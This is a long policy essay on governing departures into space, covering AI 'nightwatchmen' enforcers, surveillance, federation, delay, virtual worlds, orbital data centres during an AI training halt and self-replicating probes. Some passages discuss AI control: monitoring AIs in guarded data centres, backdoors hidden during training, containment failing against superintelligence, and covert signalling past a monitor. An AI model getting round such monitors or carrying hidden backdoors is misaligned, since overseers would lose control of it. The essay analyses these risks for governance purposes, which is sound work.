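
Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be 100 per cent reliable, which a footnote defines as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and the whole future. Over 100 billion years, the nightwatchmen in a single galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would serve a combined 10²⁰ centuries. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each nightwatchman would need a failure rate of one in 10²² per century.

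Engineers could plausibly reach that figure for random faults, such as radiation damage to a chip. If a backup has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a century, eight independent backups have one chance in 10²⁴ of all failing. But backups don't protect against a design mistake that all eight share, and settlers who wanted to get rid of the nightwatchman would have billions of years to look for one.

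A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested practicing first inside the solar system, where people could increase their resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat this about seven more times. This would probably reveal common faults while human inspectors could still reach them, but it would reveal almost nothing about faults as rare as one in 10²².

### What it would have to watch

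A nightwatchman must detect anyone building a superweapon, launching a probe or trying to disable the nightwatchman itself. Forethought thinks this might require monitoring every large industrial facility in a star system, but hopes it would not require tracking individuals, which Bostrom's tags would do. Forethought also suggests less surveillance for less serious offences, such as unpaid taxes, where missing a few cases would do little harm. Surveillance to prevent vacuum decay would have to be extremely thorough.

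The nightwatchman could not enforce the whole code by watching only large facilities. Triggering vacuum decay might take very little energy, though it might still require large equipment, and tormenting digital minds requires only a computer. To enforce the prohibition on suffering, the nightwatchman would need to know what people's computers were running. If the settlers were themselves digital minds, it would have to inspect their minds too.

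Forethought acknowledges that people who value privacy or self-determination may find such a future worth less. It mentions proposals for "structured transparency", meaning systems that give inspectors only the information they need. For example, a sniffer dog at an airport can detect explosives in a suitcase without anyone reading the letters inside. This approach would be harder to use for suffering than for explosives, because everyone agrees on what explosives are but nobody knows how to tell from a program whether it feels pain.

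The nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. Forethought suggests doing this once people have settled every star they can reach, and ideally once the expansion of the universe has put the galaxies out of each other's reach. Vacuum decay in one galaxy would then leave the others unharmed, though the nightwatchmen would no longer be there to prevent suffering. Most lives might come after the shutdown, so only a small share of people would ever live under surveillance. Stars will probably keep shining for around 100 trillion years, and 150 billion years of surveillance would be 0.15 per cent of that.

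But expansion doesn't separate stars within a galaxy, because gravity holds them together. Without nightwatchmen, a galaxy of 100 billion careless systems might last only hours, by the earlier calculation. Switching them all off would expose every galaxy to that danger separately, and probably none would survive. The nightwatchmen must therefore stay on permanently if vacuum decay is possible and settlers remain that careless. If vacuum decay is impossible, switching them off earlier wouldn't endanger any galaxy.

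### Whether anyone could write the rule against torture

Slavery and torture are hard to define for a machine, even though a ban on them sounds like the easiest part of the code to agree on. A marathon runner suffers by choice, and so does a patient who accepts a painful cure. According to readers who discussed *AI 2040*, the space supplement raises the questions of what exactly counts as a negative experience and whether a painful one might be a necessary part of a very good life. It says that even an advanced superintelligence might have to think hard to work out the precise limits.

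One reader asked why people with an AI able to answer such questions would not have it solve the rest of moral philosophy before they signed anything. A scenario author agreed that this was basically the right way to use AI, but also that making an AI good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. The author wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The difficulty matters a lot for the nightwatchman, which would have to apply the definition to strange minds for billions of years without asking anyone on Earth.

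Brainwashing is an even harder problem. In the same discussion, a critic asked what would stop believers from competing to prove their devotion by telling their AI to keep them faithful to their religion. A defender of the scenario would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept exactly the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. Past experience supports this, but the critic's worry seems more justified, because past believers had no AI to correct their doubts and their children could grow up to disagree with them.

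The defender also suggested that the rules might include a right of exit. A nightwatchman could check this more easily than it could detect brainwashing, since it would only have to make sure that anyone who asked to leave got a ship. No local ruler could then stop settlers from leaving, a freedom Cockell fears they would otherwise lose. But the right would not help someone whose AI kept them from ever wanting to leave.

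### How far present AI is from the guarantee

Forethought says it "would probably oppose" the plan without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It says that perfect reliability is not achievable today, and that no present government should have this power because the same surveillance could find dissidents as easily as terrorists. But it thinks provably secure AI with a precisely specified job will probably be possible eventually.

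The AI Futures Project's own plan gives some idea of how much work that would take. Alexander described the AI of July 2026 as slightly misaligned but still easy to get useful work from. In *AI 2040*, even AIs as capable as the greatest human geniuses stay in guarded data centres, where other AIs watch everything they do and the network is so slow that stealing an AI would take decades. The AIs then do tens of billions of researcher-years of work on making AI trustworthy. In the best case, they replace today's methods with a more mathematical kind of AI whose good behaviour people can prove.

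Some researchers doubt that even this would work. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects humans working with AIs on this problem to converge on wrong answers. Soares would rather people stopped trying to build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

The safeguards that *AI 2040* relies on in the meantime would also not work on a nightwatchman. Guards and locked data centres are useful while the people outside are stronger than the AI inside, and Alexander says they would not contain a true superintelligence. A nightwatchman has to be stronger than everyone near it to do its job. Its builders would therefore need their proof before the first launch, and they would have no other safeguard if they had made a mistake.

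Even a perfect proof would show only that the machine does what its specification describes, so people would still have to trust whoever wrote the specification and built the machine. Anyone who hid a backdoor during training would control every star that the nightwatchmen reached. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that rival powers first agree on the duties and then inspect the training process closely enough to rule out a backdoor.

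### Whether the settlers have left

If exit means leaving the regime's effective authority, the ten thousand settlers have not exited on any matter the code covers. They are bound more tightly than they were on Earth, where people can at least hope to outvote, outwit or overthrow a regime. The table compares their position with two alternatives.

| | On Earth, under the regime | At another star, with a nightwatchman | At another star, with no enforcer |
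|---|---|---|---|
| Make all other laws for themselves | Only if a state lets them | Yes | Yes |
| Build what the regime forbids | No | No | Yes |
| Be safe from a future tyranny on Earth | No | Only if Earth cannot rewrite the code | Probably |
| Be safe from other settlers' catastrophes | Not from all of them | Yes, if every nightwatchman works | No |
| Leave their own settlement | By moving to another country | Yes, if the code guarantees it | Only if local rulers allow it |
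| Overthrow the authority above them | Difficult | Impossible by design | Nobody is above them |

Even with the enforcer, settlers who want to found a monastery or a commune, or to try a new form of government, gain nearly everything that complete independence would offer. But a modest regime on Earth would also leave most of these matters alone. The main obstacle there is the laws of ordinary states, so much of what the settlers gain comes from having their own star system.

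Some people think they are free only if nobody has the power to overrule them. For them, a short code makes little difference, because the nightwatchman could still stop the settlers from doing anything, and the settlers would depend on its restraint. Forethought accepts that its plan is incompatible with some ideas of freedom. The plan's best defence is that without nightwatchmen, the settlers would depend on the restraint of every other civilisation able to destroy them.

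How well the plan hedges against a bad political order on Earth depends on who can update the nightwatchmen's code. If a tyrant on Earth could send new instructions to every nightwatchman, the settlements would offer no refuge from the tyranny. The settlers would therefore want a veto over any update from Earth, but that veto would also let them refuse a prohibition that everyone urgently needed.

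## Partial exit through federation, delay or virtual worlds

People who object to a nightwatchman mostly object to living under an authority they can neither vote out nor overthrow. A regime could offer the ten thousand a partial exit, in which they govern themselves in most matters but stay bound in a few. They might join a federation and help write its rules, or go to Mars now and leave the stars to later generations. Or they might live entirely by their own laws somewhere they could not harm anyone else, such as a virtual world.

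### A federation of planets

Crawford agrees with Deudney that settling space without a government would be dangerous, but would extend government to the settlements instead of keeping everyone on Earth. Under Crawford's interplanetary federalism, each settlement governs its own internal affairs. A common authority, in which all the settlements have representatives, handles only what none of them can handle alone, such as preventing wars between them.

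Crawford's model is the United States, which began with 13 states near the Atlantic coast and has since added 37. Crawford writes that Hawaii, which joined in 1959 from the middle of the Pacific, might as well be a colony on Mars as far as the federal institutions are concerned. A planet with many towns could form its own federation and join the larger one as a single member.

If the ten thousand settlers joined, they would choose their own taxes, schools and police. The ban on the pathogen would be federal law, enforced by inspectors on Mars as on Earth, but the settlers would have a vote on it. They would also have some protection from the local tyrants Cockell expects, because a federal constitution can guarantee rights that local governments cannot revoke. Crawford points out that none of the 37 later American states has become totalitarian, but Southern states kept most of their Black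 citizens from voting for decades after the Civil War, under the same constitution.

The settlers' vote might be worth very little. If seats followed population, ten thousand people out of eight billion would be entitled to less than a thousandth of a seat in a parliament of 500. If every member had equal seats, as American states do in the Senate, a few hundred small towns could outvote Earth, and anyone who wanted more votes could found more towns. The United States compromised with one chamber of each kind and requires both to agree. If a federation of Earth and Mars did the same, either side could block a new ban that everyone urgently needed.

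Crawford expects all this to take most of a century. The United Nations could first take charge of space, perhaps by giving the job to its defunct Trusteeship Council. A world space agency might follow, then a federal world government, and finally an interplanetary one. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) is more doubtful about the early steps, judging from precedents on Earth that new space treaties are unlikely to succeed and that a global space agency might have little power over states. The 1979 Moon Agreement, for example, would have made space-faring countries share their gains under a new international regime, but only 17 states have joined, and none of them can launch a spacecraft.

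Crawford (2017), in *Space, World Government, and a ‘Vast Future’ for Humanity*, also takes seriously an objection from Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations. Morgenthau thought a world community would have to exist before a world state could, just as Americans already felt that they were one people before they wrote their constitution in 1787. Crawford hopes that joint projects like the International Space Station, and pictures of the whole Earth from space, will help to create that community. This might work for people on Earth, but children on Mars, who would know Earth as a bright dot in the sky, might feel much less connected to it.

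### How far a federation can reach

Crawford argues that if a federation could work in 18th-century America, one can work throughout the solar system, despite its size. The argument uses Deudney's concept of "effective distance", the time it takes to get a message from one place to another. In 1787 a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks, whereas a radio message from Earth reaches even Pluto in about five hours. If the message to Georgia took three weeks, Pluto is about 100 times closer to Earth, in effective distance, than Georgia was to New Hampshire.

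People could run elections and courts at that distance, but debates would be slower. Even between Earth and Mars, according to The Space Review, people would have to exchange messages instead of conversing. A Martian member of parliament would have to live on Earth, just as a delegate from Georgia had to live in the capital.

But effective distance measures how fast people can communicate, and a safety regime must also be able to stop them physically. In 1787 soldiers could reach Georgia almost as fast as a letter. News of a breach on Mars would reach Earth within 22 minutes, but police from Earth might need 33 months to get to Mars. A federation would therefore need officers who already lived there. The settlers might accept these officers more readily than a foreign garrison, because the officers would work for a government the settlers had helped elect, and many could be Martians themselves.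 But a few local officers could not keep control if the whole town turned against the federation.

Stars are too far apart even for timely communication. The nearest one is far beyond Kevin Kohler's three-month limit for past empires, and *Planetary Unity and Galactic Empires*, a blog post, puts the limit slightly higher, at about 110 days' journey. If a parliament on Earth asked settlers at that star to approve a law, it would wait more than eight years for the answer, and most of the members who proposed the law might be out of office by then. A representative travelling at a tenth of light speed would need 42 years to take up a seat.

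*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) gives a larger radius, concluding that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not hope to rule colonies farther away than light travels in a lifetime. For a lifetime of 80 years, that radius would include about 5,000 star systems. But this is an upper limit, and according to the same paper, collective action, which a federation constantly needs, would become impossible once delays are a substantial fraction of a lifetime. Faster-than-light travel would solve the problem, but according to Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, it would require either an enormous amount of exotic matter or a change to gravity itself.

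Haqq-Misra notes that the Outer Space Treaty applies in interstellar space as it does on the Moon, so a government would still owe "continuing supervision" to a private starship, though it probably couldn't send anyone to inspect it. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), Crawford leaves open whether interstellar political institutions are possible, and wonders whether isolated colonies founded as liberal democracies would slide into dictatorship.

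### A union that nobody may leave

The American Constitution had no rule on whether a state could leave. In 1860 and 1861, eleven states declared they had left, chiefly to protect slavery, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that a state could leave only through revolution or with the consent of the other states.

Crawford doesn't count the American Civil War as a failure of federalism, and cites Ira Straus, who argues that no constitution acceptable to all 13 original states could have prevented it. Straus also argues that federalism reduced the number of wars, because the states would probably have fought each other many times, rather than once, if they had been separate countries. Crawford finds some support for this by comparing the wars fought in North and South America after independence.

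Nobody can know how many wars 13 separate countries would have fought. Even if Straus is right, one war is better than many only if people can recover from it. Crawford writes that a society able to move asteroids would have millions of times more destructive power than today's nuclear arsenals. An interplanetary federation might not survive a single civil war, so it needs an agreed way for members to leave even more than the United States did.

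The European Union's treaty lets a member leave after giving notice, and Britain left peacefully in 2020. But the European Union doesn't exist to prevent its members from causing human extinction, so the remaining members lost little safety when Britain left. A safety federation could adopt a similar clause that let a member leave the common parliament, courts and taxes, while a separate agreement kept it bound by the short list of bans and the accompanying inspections.

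An exit clause should also settle who gets to decide. About 3.5 million enslaved people lived in the states that formed the Confederacy, and they had no say in the decision to secede. If a Martian government wanted to leave with a million digital minds in its computers, the federation would need to find out whether those minds wanted to go, and offer a home to any that did not.

### Waiting before leaving for the stars

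Since a federation could not govern other stars, the regime might let people settle the solar system but postpone departures beyond it. One reason to wait, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, is that a rush to settle independently could make it much harder for all of humanity to agree on anything, such as banning a weapon or taking time to reflect on what sort of future to build. Today about 200 governments would have to agree, and they can contact each other within a second. If a hundred groups had left for other stars, a ban covering everyone would need their agreement too, and messages to some of them would take decades to arrive.

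Caleb Peppiatt, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, makes a more formal argument in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering. According to Peppiatt, people should not do something now if four conditions hold:

- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a real risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can say how bad the catastrophe would be.
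- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- People can postpone it without losing comparable benefits.

Peppiatt worries most about suffering risks, including factory farming on new planets, lasting tyrannies and the mistreatment of digital minds. Peppiatt thinks all four conditions hold for seeding other star systems with microbes, launching self-replicating probes and founding independent colonies that can expand further. Settlement within the solar system is exempt because governments may be able to control it more reliably. The ten thousand could therefore go to Mars, but presumably without the means to build starships there.

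The fourth condition is the hardest to judge, because how much is lost by waiting depends on who waits. Humanity as a whole would lose almost nothing. Because the universe is expanding, nothing that leaves today can ever reach a place now more than about 16.6 billion light years away, the figure used in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022). That limit shrinks by about one light year every year, so waiting a thousand years would put about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable universe out of reach. If the wait lowered the chance of losing everything by one in a million, the expected gain would be more than five times the loss.

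The ten thousand would lose their only chance to go, and they might be waiting under a government that was getting worse. If it became a permanent dictatorship, the decision to stay would have been irreversible too, and Peppiatt's reasoning would also count against staying. Crawford similarly worries that if humanity stayed out of space for several centuries, as Deudney proposes, it might miss its chance to gain a foothold it needs to survive. This is a weaker objection to Peppiatt, who would allow that foothold.

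Peppiatt's third condition could turn a delay into a permanent ban, since people can always imagine a catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent. To avoid this, the regime could announce in advance what would end the delay. The delay might end when a particular question is answered, such as whether anyone could trigger vacuum decay, or on a fixed date unless the regime justifies an extension.

### Who could make everyone wait

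Postponing departures until there is a world government seems circular, because stopping every departure would already require something like a world government. Without one, careful groups would wait while reckless groups left and took the best places. 80,000 Hours accepts that a serious delay might require an unrealistic amount of agreement between countries, since companies want the profits and governments fear a rival will dominate space.

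Keeping groups from leaving may not require a world government, because stopping a rocket on its launch pad takes much less power than governing people around another star. Few countries and companies can launch anything large, so an agreement among them might be enough to prevent departures for several decades. Assadi counts strong coordination between states as an alternative to world government for restraining competition. The agreement would probably need inspectors at launch sites and penalties for any country that let a forbidden ship go, but it wouldn't need a common government for everything else.

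Governments may also find it easier to agree about distant stars than about nearby resources. 80,000 Hours reasons that countries care little about gains that are centuries away, so they can be generous with them. Antarctica is a partial precedent. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* says that people once expected to mine the continent and use it for strategic control, but decided that it was worth more as a place for science and wildlife. No world government forced that decision. But mining Antarctica would have been difficult and expensive, so countries have had little temptation to break the agreement.

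Jordan Stone expects in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that a later ship could catch the first one to leave, so the regime might not need to stop the first. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take 420 years to reach the nearest star, while one travelling at 10 per cent would take 42. Earth could therefore wait 378 years before sending the faster ship and still have it arrive at the same time. Earth should send it early enough to arrive first, because settlers who had already built defences might refuse to let anyone in. The delay strategy would fail permanently only once a ship left that no later ship could overtake.

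80,000 Hours also proposes that countries agree to make every uncrewed mission able to receive and act on later messages from Earth. If people came to think a settlement was a mistake, they could still change its course. The settlers would have reason to dislike this, since a tyrant on Earth could use the same channel.

### Self-rule inside a virtual world

One plan in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* would let people live as digital minds in virtual worlds. Machines would maintain these worlds, and residents could not affect anything outside them. Stone believes digital minds could have experiences, and expects them to need less energy than living bodies. The philosopher David Pearce and others have argued that digital consciousness is impossible. If they are right, everyone who moved into such a world would die.

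If Stone is right, the residents would have a kind of freedom that they couldn't have on any planet. They could live much as people do in Nozick's thought experiment about self-made worlds, and could experiment with forbidden machines in a simulation without an explosion hurting anyone outside.

It would be hard to seal such a world without also trapping the people in it. Suppose each of the ten thousand residents may answer yes or no once a month when asked whether they want to leave. Together they would give 120,000 answers a year. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, each of which takes two yes-or-no answers to encode. If the residents agreed on a code, they could send two genomes a year to an accomplice who saw their answers. The regime could let only a machine see the answers, but anyone who left would still take their memories with them. The regime would have to search those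 memories, keep the person inside, or allow people to move only to another virtual world.

The residents would also depend completely on whoever ran the computers, who could slow them down, alter them or switch them off. They couldn't fight back, because the plan requires that they have no power outside the virtual world. Moving there would therefore not protect them from a tyrannical regime. A regime that wanted to protect every mind would also have to monitor the virtual world for cruelty, so the residents would lose some of the privacy they had moved there to find.

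### Probes that bring resources home

Stone also considers sending machines to other stars to gather energy and materials without founding any society there. Humanity would gain some of these resources, and there would be no distant government to rebel. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone combines this with virtual worlds, so that people expand only into digital space and use the physical universe only for supplies.

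Sending resources home quickly is wasteful. Suppose a probe sends back hydrogen to fuel fusion reactors. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent of the energy contained in its mass, and accelerating it to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 0.5 per cent. Accelerating the hydrogen would therefore use over 70 per cent of the energy it could supply, and slowing it down would take more. At a hundredth of the speed of light, accelerating it would use less than 1 per cent of that energy, but a delivery from the nearest star would take 420 years.

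Distance also limits how much the probes could bring back. If they returned at the same speed they went out, they could go only half as far as settlers who never returned, so they could use only an eighth of the volume that settlers could reach.

It's also unclear whether such probes would be safer than settlers. Stone worries about powerful actors in space, and defines "actor" to include an AI system with goals. A machine that builds mines and power plants many light years from help has to repair itself and make its own decisions. If it can also copy itself, it can do most of what settlers could. The regime would have to trust it about as much as it would have to trust a nightwatchman. Simpler machines that couldn't copy themselves would be safer, but people would have to build each one at home.

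These probes would not help a group that wanted to live under its own laws. They might make its position worse, because all the new wealth would flow to a place the regime controlled.

### Going too far to come back

A group could also travel so far that it could never harm the people it had left. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* suggests using the expansion of the universe for this, and Olson has worked out the distances. In effect, Olson treats 16.6 billion light years as a travel budget. A ship that goes a distance *R* at a fraction *v* of the speed of light uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, and a signal sent home from there uses up another *R*. The settlers can reach home with a signal only if

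*R*/*v* + *R* ≤ 16.6 billion light years

Nothing that settlers sent or set off beyond a certain distance could ever reach home. That distance is about 8.3 billion light years if their ship travels at almost the speed of light, and about 5.5 billion if it travels at half that speed. Olson compares settling such a region to settling the inside of a black hole, at least from the point of view of the people at home.

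Moving to Andromeda would not be enough to end contact, because gravity will keep our group of galaxies together. Even settlers in the nearest large galaxy outside the group, about six million light years away, could exchange some 2,770 messages with our galaxy before contact ended, counting each direction separately.

The bigger problem is that the settlers could stop at any galaxy before passing the limit, build whatever they liked and send it back. In Olson's model, a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would take about 12 billion years to pass the limit, and a slower ship would take longer. The regime would therefore need something like a nightwatchman on board for nearly as long as the universe has existed, or a ship that could not stop early.

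The separation would also be uneven, because a message sent from home early enough could still reach the settlers, but people at home would never receive an answer. They could warn against cruelty to digital minds and never learn whether the settlers had listened. Permanent separation could therefore satisfy a regime meant only to protect Earth, but not one meant to protect every mind.

### Which dissenters would accept

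Whether a group would accept partial exit depends on why it wants to leave. The table compares five common reasons.

| What the group wants | Federation | Waiting | Virtual world | Resource-only probes | Permanent separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own laws and customs | Yes, in most matters | Yes, within the solar system | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freedom from inspection | No | No | Only if nobody checks for cruelty | No | Only after billions of years |
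| To build what the regime forbids | No | No | Only in simulation | No | Only after billions of years |
| A refuge if Earth turns bad | Partly | No | No | No | Eventually |
| Wealth from other stars | No | Later | Only if others supply it | Yes | Yes |

A settler who shared Peter Thiel's politics could accept a federation as easily as a modest regime on Earth. A religious community could probably accept a federation too, but it might reject a virtual world if its faith required a living body or pilgrimage to a real place. A group of artists or game designers might prefer a virtual world to Mars.

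The ten thousand would find the choice harder, because they want both to govern themselves and to escape surveillance. Federation would give them self-government but keep the cameras in their laboratories. They might still accept if they could help decide where the cameras went and who saw the recordings.

People who fear a future tyranny have the best reason to refuse a partial exit. A federation would help them a little, since Martian officials could resist orders from a dictator on Earth, but the dictator might already control the federal government. Delay or a virtual world would leave them within Earth's reach for as long as a tyranny was likely to matter.

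## Three departure proposals judged

Suppose the official receives three new applications. A company wants to run a computing station in orbit during a worldwide halt on training advanced AI. Ten thousand people want to live on an asteroid and create digital minds, which the law of their home country forbids. The third applicant wants to send a self-replicating probe to the nearest star. Companies are already building hardware for something like the first proposal, but nobody can yet carry out the other two.

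### A computing station during a halt on AI training

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio in the United States, allowed SpaceX to put up to a million data centres into orbit. Riley (2026) reports that SpaceX will lose the licence unless it has one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040 (*FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*). Elon Musk has said the first satellite could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027.

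*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) lists similar plans by other companies, and *Стартап Orbital предложил запустить до 100 000 дата-центровых спутников* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes one by the start-up Orbital.

| Operator | Satellites planned | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,000,000 | Has an FCC licence |
| Orbital | 100,000 | Has applied to the FCC |
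| Starcloud | 88,000 | Has applied to the FCC and launched one test satellite |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | Has applied to the FCC |
| Adaspace (China) | 2,800 | Has launched the first 12 |

Starcloud's test satellite, launched in November 2025, carries a single Nvidia H100 chip in a package the size of a small refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Starcloud says it trained a very small language model on the satellite a month later.

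The planned satellites are much more powerful. The computer scientist van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, estimates that the newest Starlink design gets about 100 kilowatts from its solar panels, nearly enough for a modern rack of AI chips. SpaceX is building its first Starmind satellite around one such rack, with 72 Nvidia processors. Even if these were no faster than H100s, a single satellite would have more than four times Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 unmonitored H100s.

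Training one large model across thousands of satellites would be hard. Racks on the ground exchange data through a dense web of cables, but in van Berkel's model each satellite passes data by laser to only four or six neighbours. Van Berkel roughly estimates that this would make training at least 100 times more expensive. At 100 times, 8,000 satellites working together would do about as much training as 80 racks on the ground. Faster lasers would narrow the gap. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) proposes links 100 times faster than van Berkel assumes, though van Berkel thinks the network would still be worse than one on the ground.

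This does not make orbit safe, because a single satellite can train a model without waiting for data from others. A modern rack can do about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If it used 40 per cent of that capacity for five years, roughly the life of a satellite in low orbit, it would do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is somewhat more than outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the same satellite could train a better model every year. It could then send a finished model with a trillion parameters to another satellite in under three minutes.

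The regime would at least know where the computers were. A Starmind satellite is 70 to 75 metres long, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A single 5-gigawatt station would need solar panels 4 kilometres across, and Marcy calculates that it would outshine Venus. But observers on the ground couldn't tell what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing AI, which uses the same sunlight and gives off the same heat as training a new model.

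Inspection would also be legally easier on the Moon than in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty opens stations on the Moon to visitors from other member states, but it gives nobody a right to board a satellite. Boyle (2026), in *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*, reports that Starcloud's payload will stay in orbit around the Moon when it goes there in 2028, so the right to visit would not cover it.

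Szondy describes orbital data centres as a way to sidestep regulatory limits on the ground. They may avoid planning permission, but they would not escape a halt on AI that the United States had joined, because it keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers and has to supervise them. SpaceX would have to obey the halt in orbit as it would in Texas. The FCC's licence would be a poor way to enforce this because it covers only a backup radio, so Congress would need to pass a separate law on what the computers may do. A data centre would leave the regime only if it belonged to a country that had not joined the halt or had withdrawn from it.

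Even then it would need Earth. SpaceX says its goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year needs thousands of flights a year. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, the rocket SpaceX would use. (Canales once worked for Viasat, which opposed the licence.) At Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a gigawatt takes about 50 launches, so 145 flights could add 2.9 gigawatts a year. At that rate, with satellites that last five years, the fleet could not exceed about 14.5 gigawatts. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) puts the mass at 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. At 40, the limit would be about 3.6 gigawatts.

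If the launches stopped, nearly all the fleet would be gone within about five years. Smaller operators would find rockets even harder to get. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, expects bookings to become difficult once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 in 2028. The chips also come from Earth. Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reports that Nvidia worked with SpaceX to redesign its latest platform for space.

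Cost would be a weaker protection. In the four independent cost models Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs about one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground. A company would usually build on the ground if it could. During a halt it couldn't, and it might gladly pay triple to train the only new model in the world.

The company's best argument is that running approved models in orbit harms nobody and takes no power from any grid. But every satellite launched for that purpose could also be used to break the halt, and a leaked model could spread worldwide within hours. A regime that found a breach could order a shutdown in less than a second, but if the operator refused, the regime might have to shoot down the satellite. Marcy warns that one collision can produce thousands of fragments, which then hit other satellites.

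The official should therefore approve the station only if it stays inside the regime. Its country must have joined the halt, and its chips must stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Engineers would have to fit these locks before launch, when inspectors can still test them. If somebody later found a way to disable the locks by radio, the official should refuse all further satellites, because nobody could go up and repair the thousands already in orbit.

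### An asteroid habitat that creates digital minds

The asteroid settlers could grow their own food and make their own chips, so the regime could not control them with an embargo. If their asteroid orbited 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth does, in the middle of the main belt, radio messages would take 14 to 31 minutes each way. An efficient flight would take about 15 months, and the wait for a launch date could be slightly longer than that, so police might need 31 months to get there. That is a little less than for Mars, although the asteroid is farther away, because good launch dates come more often.

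If a digital mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is one of many guesses about the human brain, a rack could run 500 minds. If the settlers also have a gigawatt of power for computers, they could run 8,000 racks by Van Berkel's estimate. That gives four million minds, or 400 for every settler.

A regime that guards only Earth has little reason to object to the minds themselves. The ban on creating them is a law of the settlers' home country, and people often move abroad because they dislike a law at home. The home country may still have jurisdiction over the habitat, but enforcing its domestic laws there is not the regime's job.

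The regime should worry about what four million minds could build. They could work all day without food or air, and the settlers could copy the best engineers among them. If we also assume that the habitat doubled its computing power every two years, it would have four billion minds after 20 years. At that rate, it could become a serious rival to Earth long before its human population grew much.

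So this regime should let the settlers go but limit the power they use for computing. A gigawatt at that distance needs about 22 square kilometres of solar panels, which telescopes could find, and a nuclear reactor would give off heat. The regime should also track any asteroid the settlers might move and screen software sent from the habitat. The power limit is the hardest of these to enforce, because prosperous settlers will want to expand and police would take 31 months to reach them. If tests showed that the minds could redesign themselves into a superintelligence, the habitat would be an AI project, and this regime too should refuse to let the settlers go.

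A regime that guards every mind faces a different decision, because the settlers would be outnumbered 400 to one by those they created. Its police would also be much too slow. If the minds ran a hundred times faster than human ones, the 31 months before help arrived would feel to them like more than 250 years. (At that speed the same computers could run only 40,000 of them.)

The settlers could answer that the home country's law is a prejudice and that their minds would live wonderful lives. If they are right, a refusal prevents millions of good lives, and a regime meant to take every mind's welfare into account should count that as a large loss. Whether the loss outweighs the danger depends on how heavily the regime counts suffering. Suppose a good life counts as 1, a miserable one as −10, and all the minds share the same fate. Creating them then does more good than harm on average only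 if the chance of misery is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If misery counted only as −1, the limit would be 50 per cent.

Without a test for suffering, nobody could show that the chance was below 9 per cent. Inspectors could ask the minds whether they were suffering, but the minds' makers could have trained them to say they were happy.

The settlers' claim to liberty also counts against them. They say that people may leave an order they reject, but the digital minds they host would live on computers the settlers controlled. A digital mind could in principle leave more easily than a human, because the settlers could transmit it by radio to a host elsewhere. The regime could ask the settlers to guarantee this way out, and to let every mind speak privately to an inspector who lived in the habitat. But the settlers could stop the transmissions years before police arrived.

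This regime should refuse permission to create the minds. It also shouldn't let the settlers leave with the computers to run millions of them unless it can keep enforcers on the asteroid. The settlers could still live there without such computers, but even that would be risky because they could probably build some later. A reliable test for suffering could reverse the verdict. If it showed that such programs felt nothing, neither regime would need to protect them. If some did feel pain, inspectors in the habitat would at least know which ones to look for.

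### A self-replicating probe to the nearest star

The third applicant's probe would travel at 10 per cent of the speed of light and reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, after 42 years. It would then build factories, more probes and eventually a settlement.

People on Earth could still call off the mission for most of the journey. A radio message travels ten times faster than the probe, so an order to stop would reach the destination before the probe did if it were sent within about 38 years of launch. If the probe did not obey, a ship travelling twice as fast could leave up to 21 years after it and still get there first.

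The problem gets much worse after the probe arrives. If it started building something forbidden on its first day, observers on Earth would see it 4.2 years later, and their earliest possible response, a radio command for example, would arrive 8.4 years after the offence. Ships as fast as the probe would arrive about 46 years after it. If the number of factories doubled every two years, there would by then be more than eight million times as many.

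The number of settlements also grows over longer periods. Suppose each one survives and founds two more every 500 years, so the total triples each time. Suppose also that each has the official's earlier one-in-a-million chance per century of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone everywhere.

| Years after arrival | Settlements | Chance of a catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 0.0005% |
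| 1,000 | 9 | 0.002% |
| 3,000 | 729 | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 59,049 | 14% |
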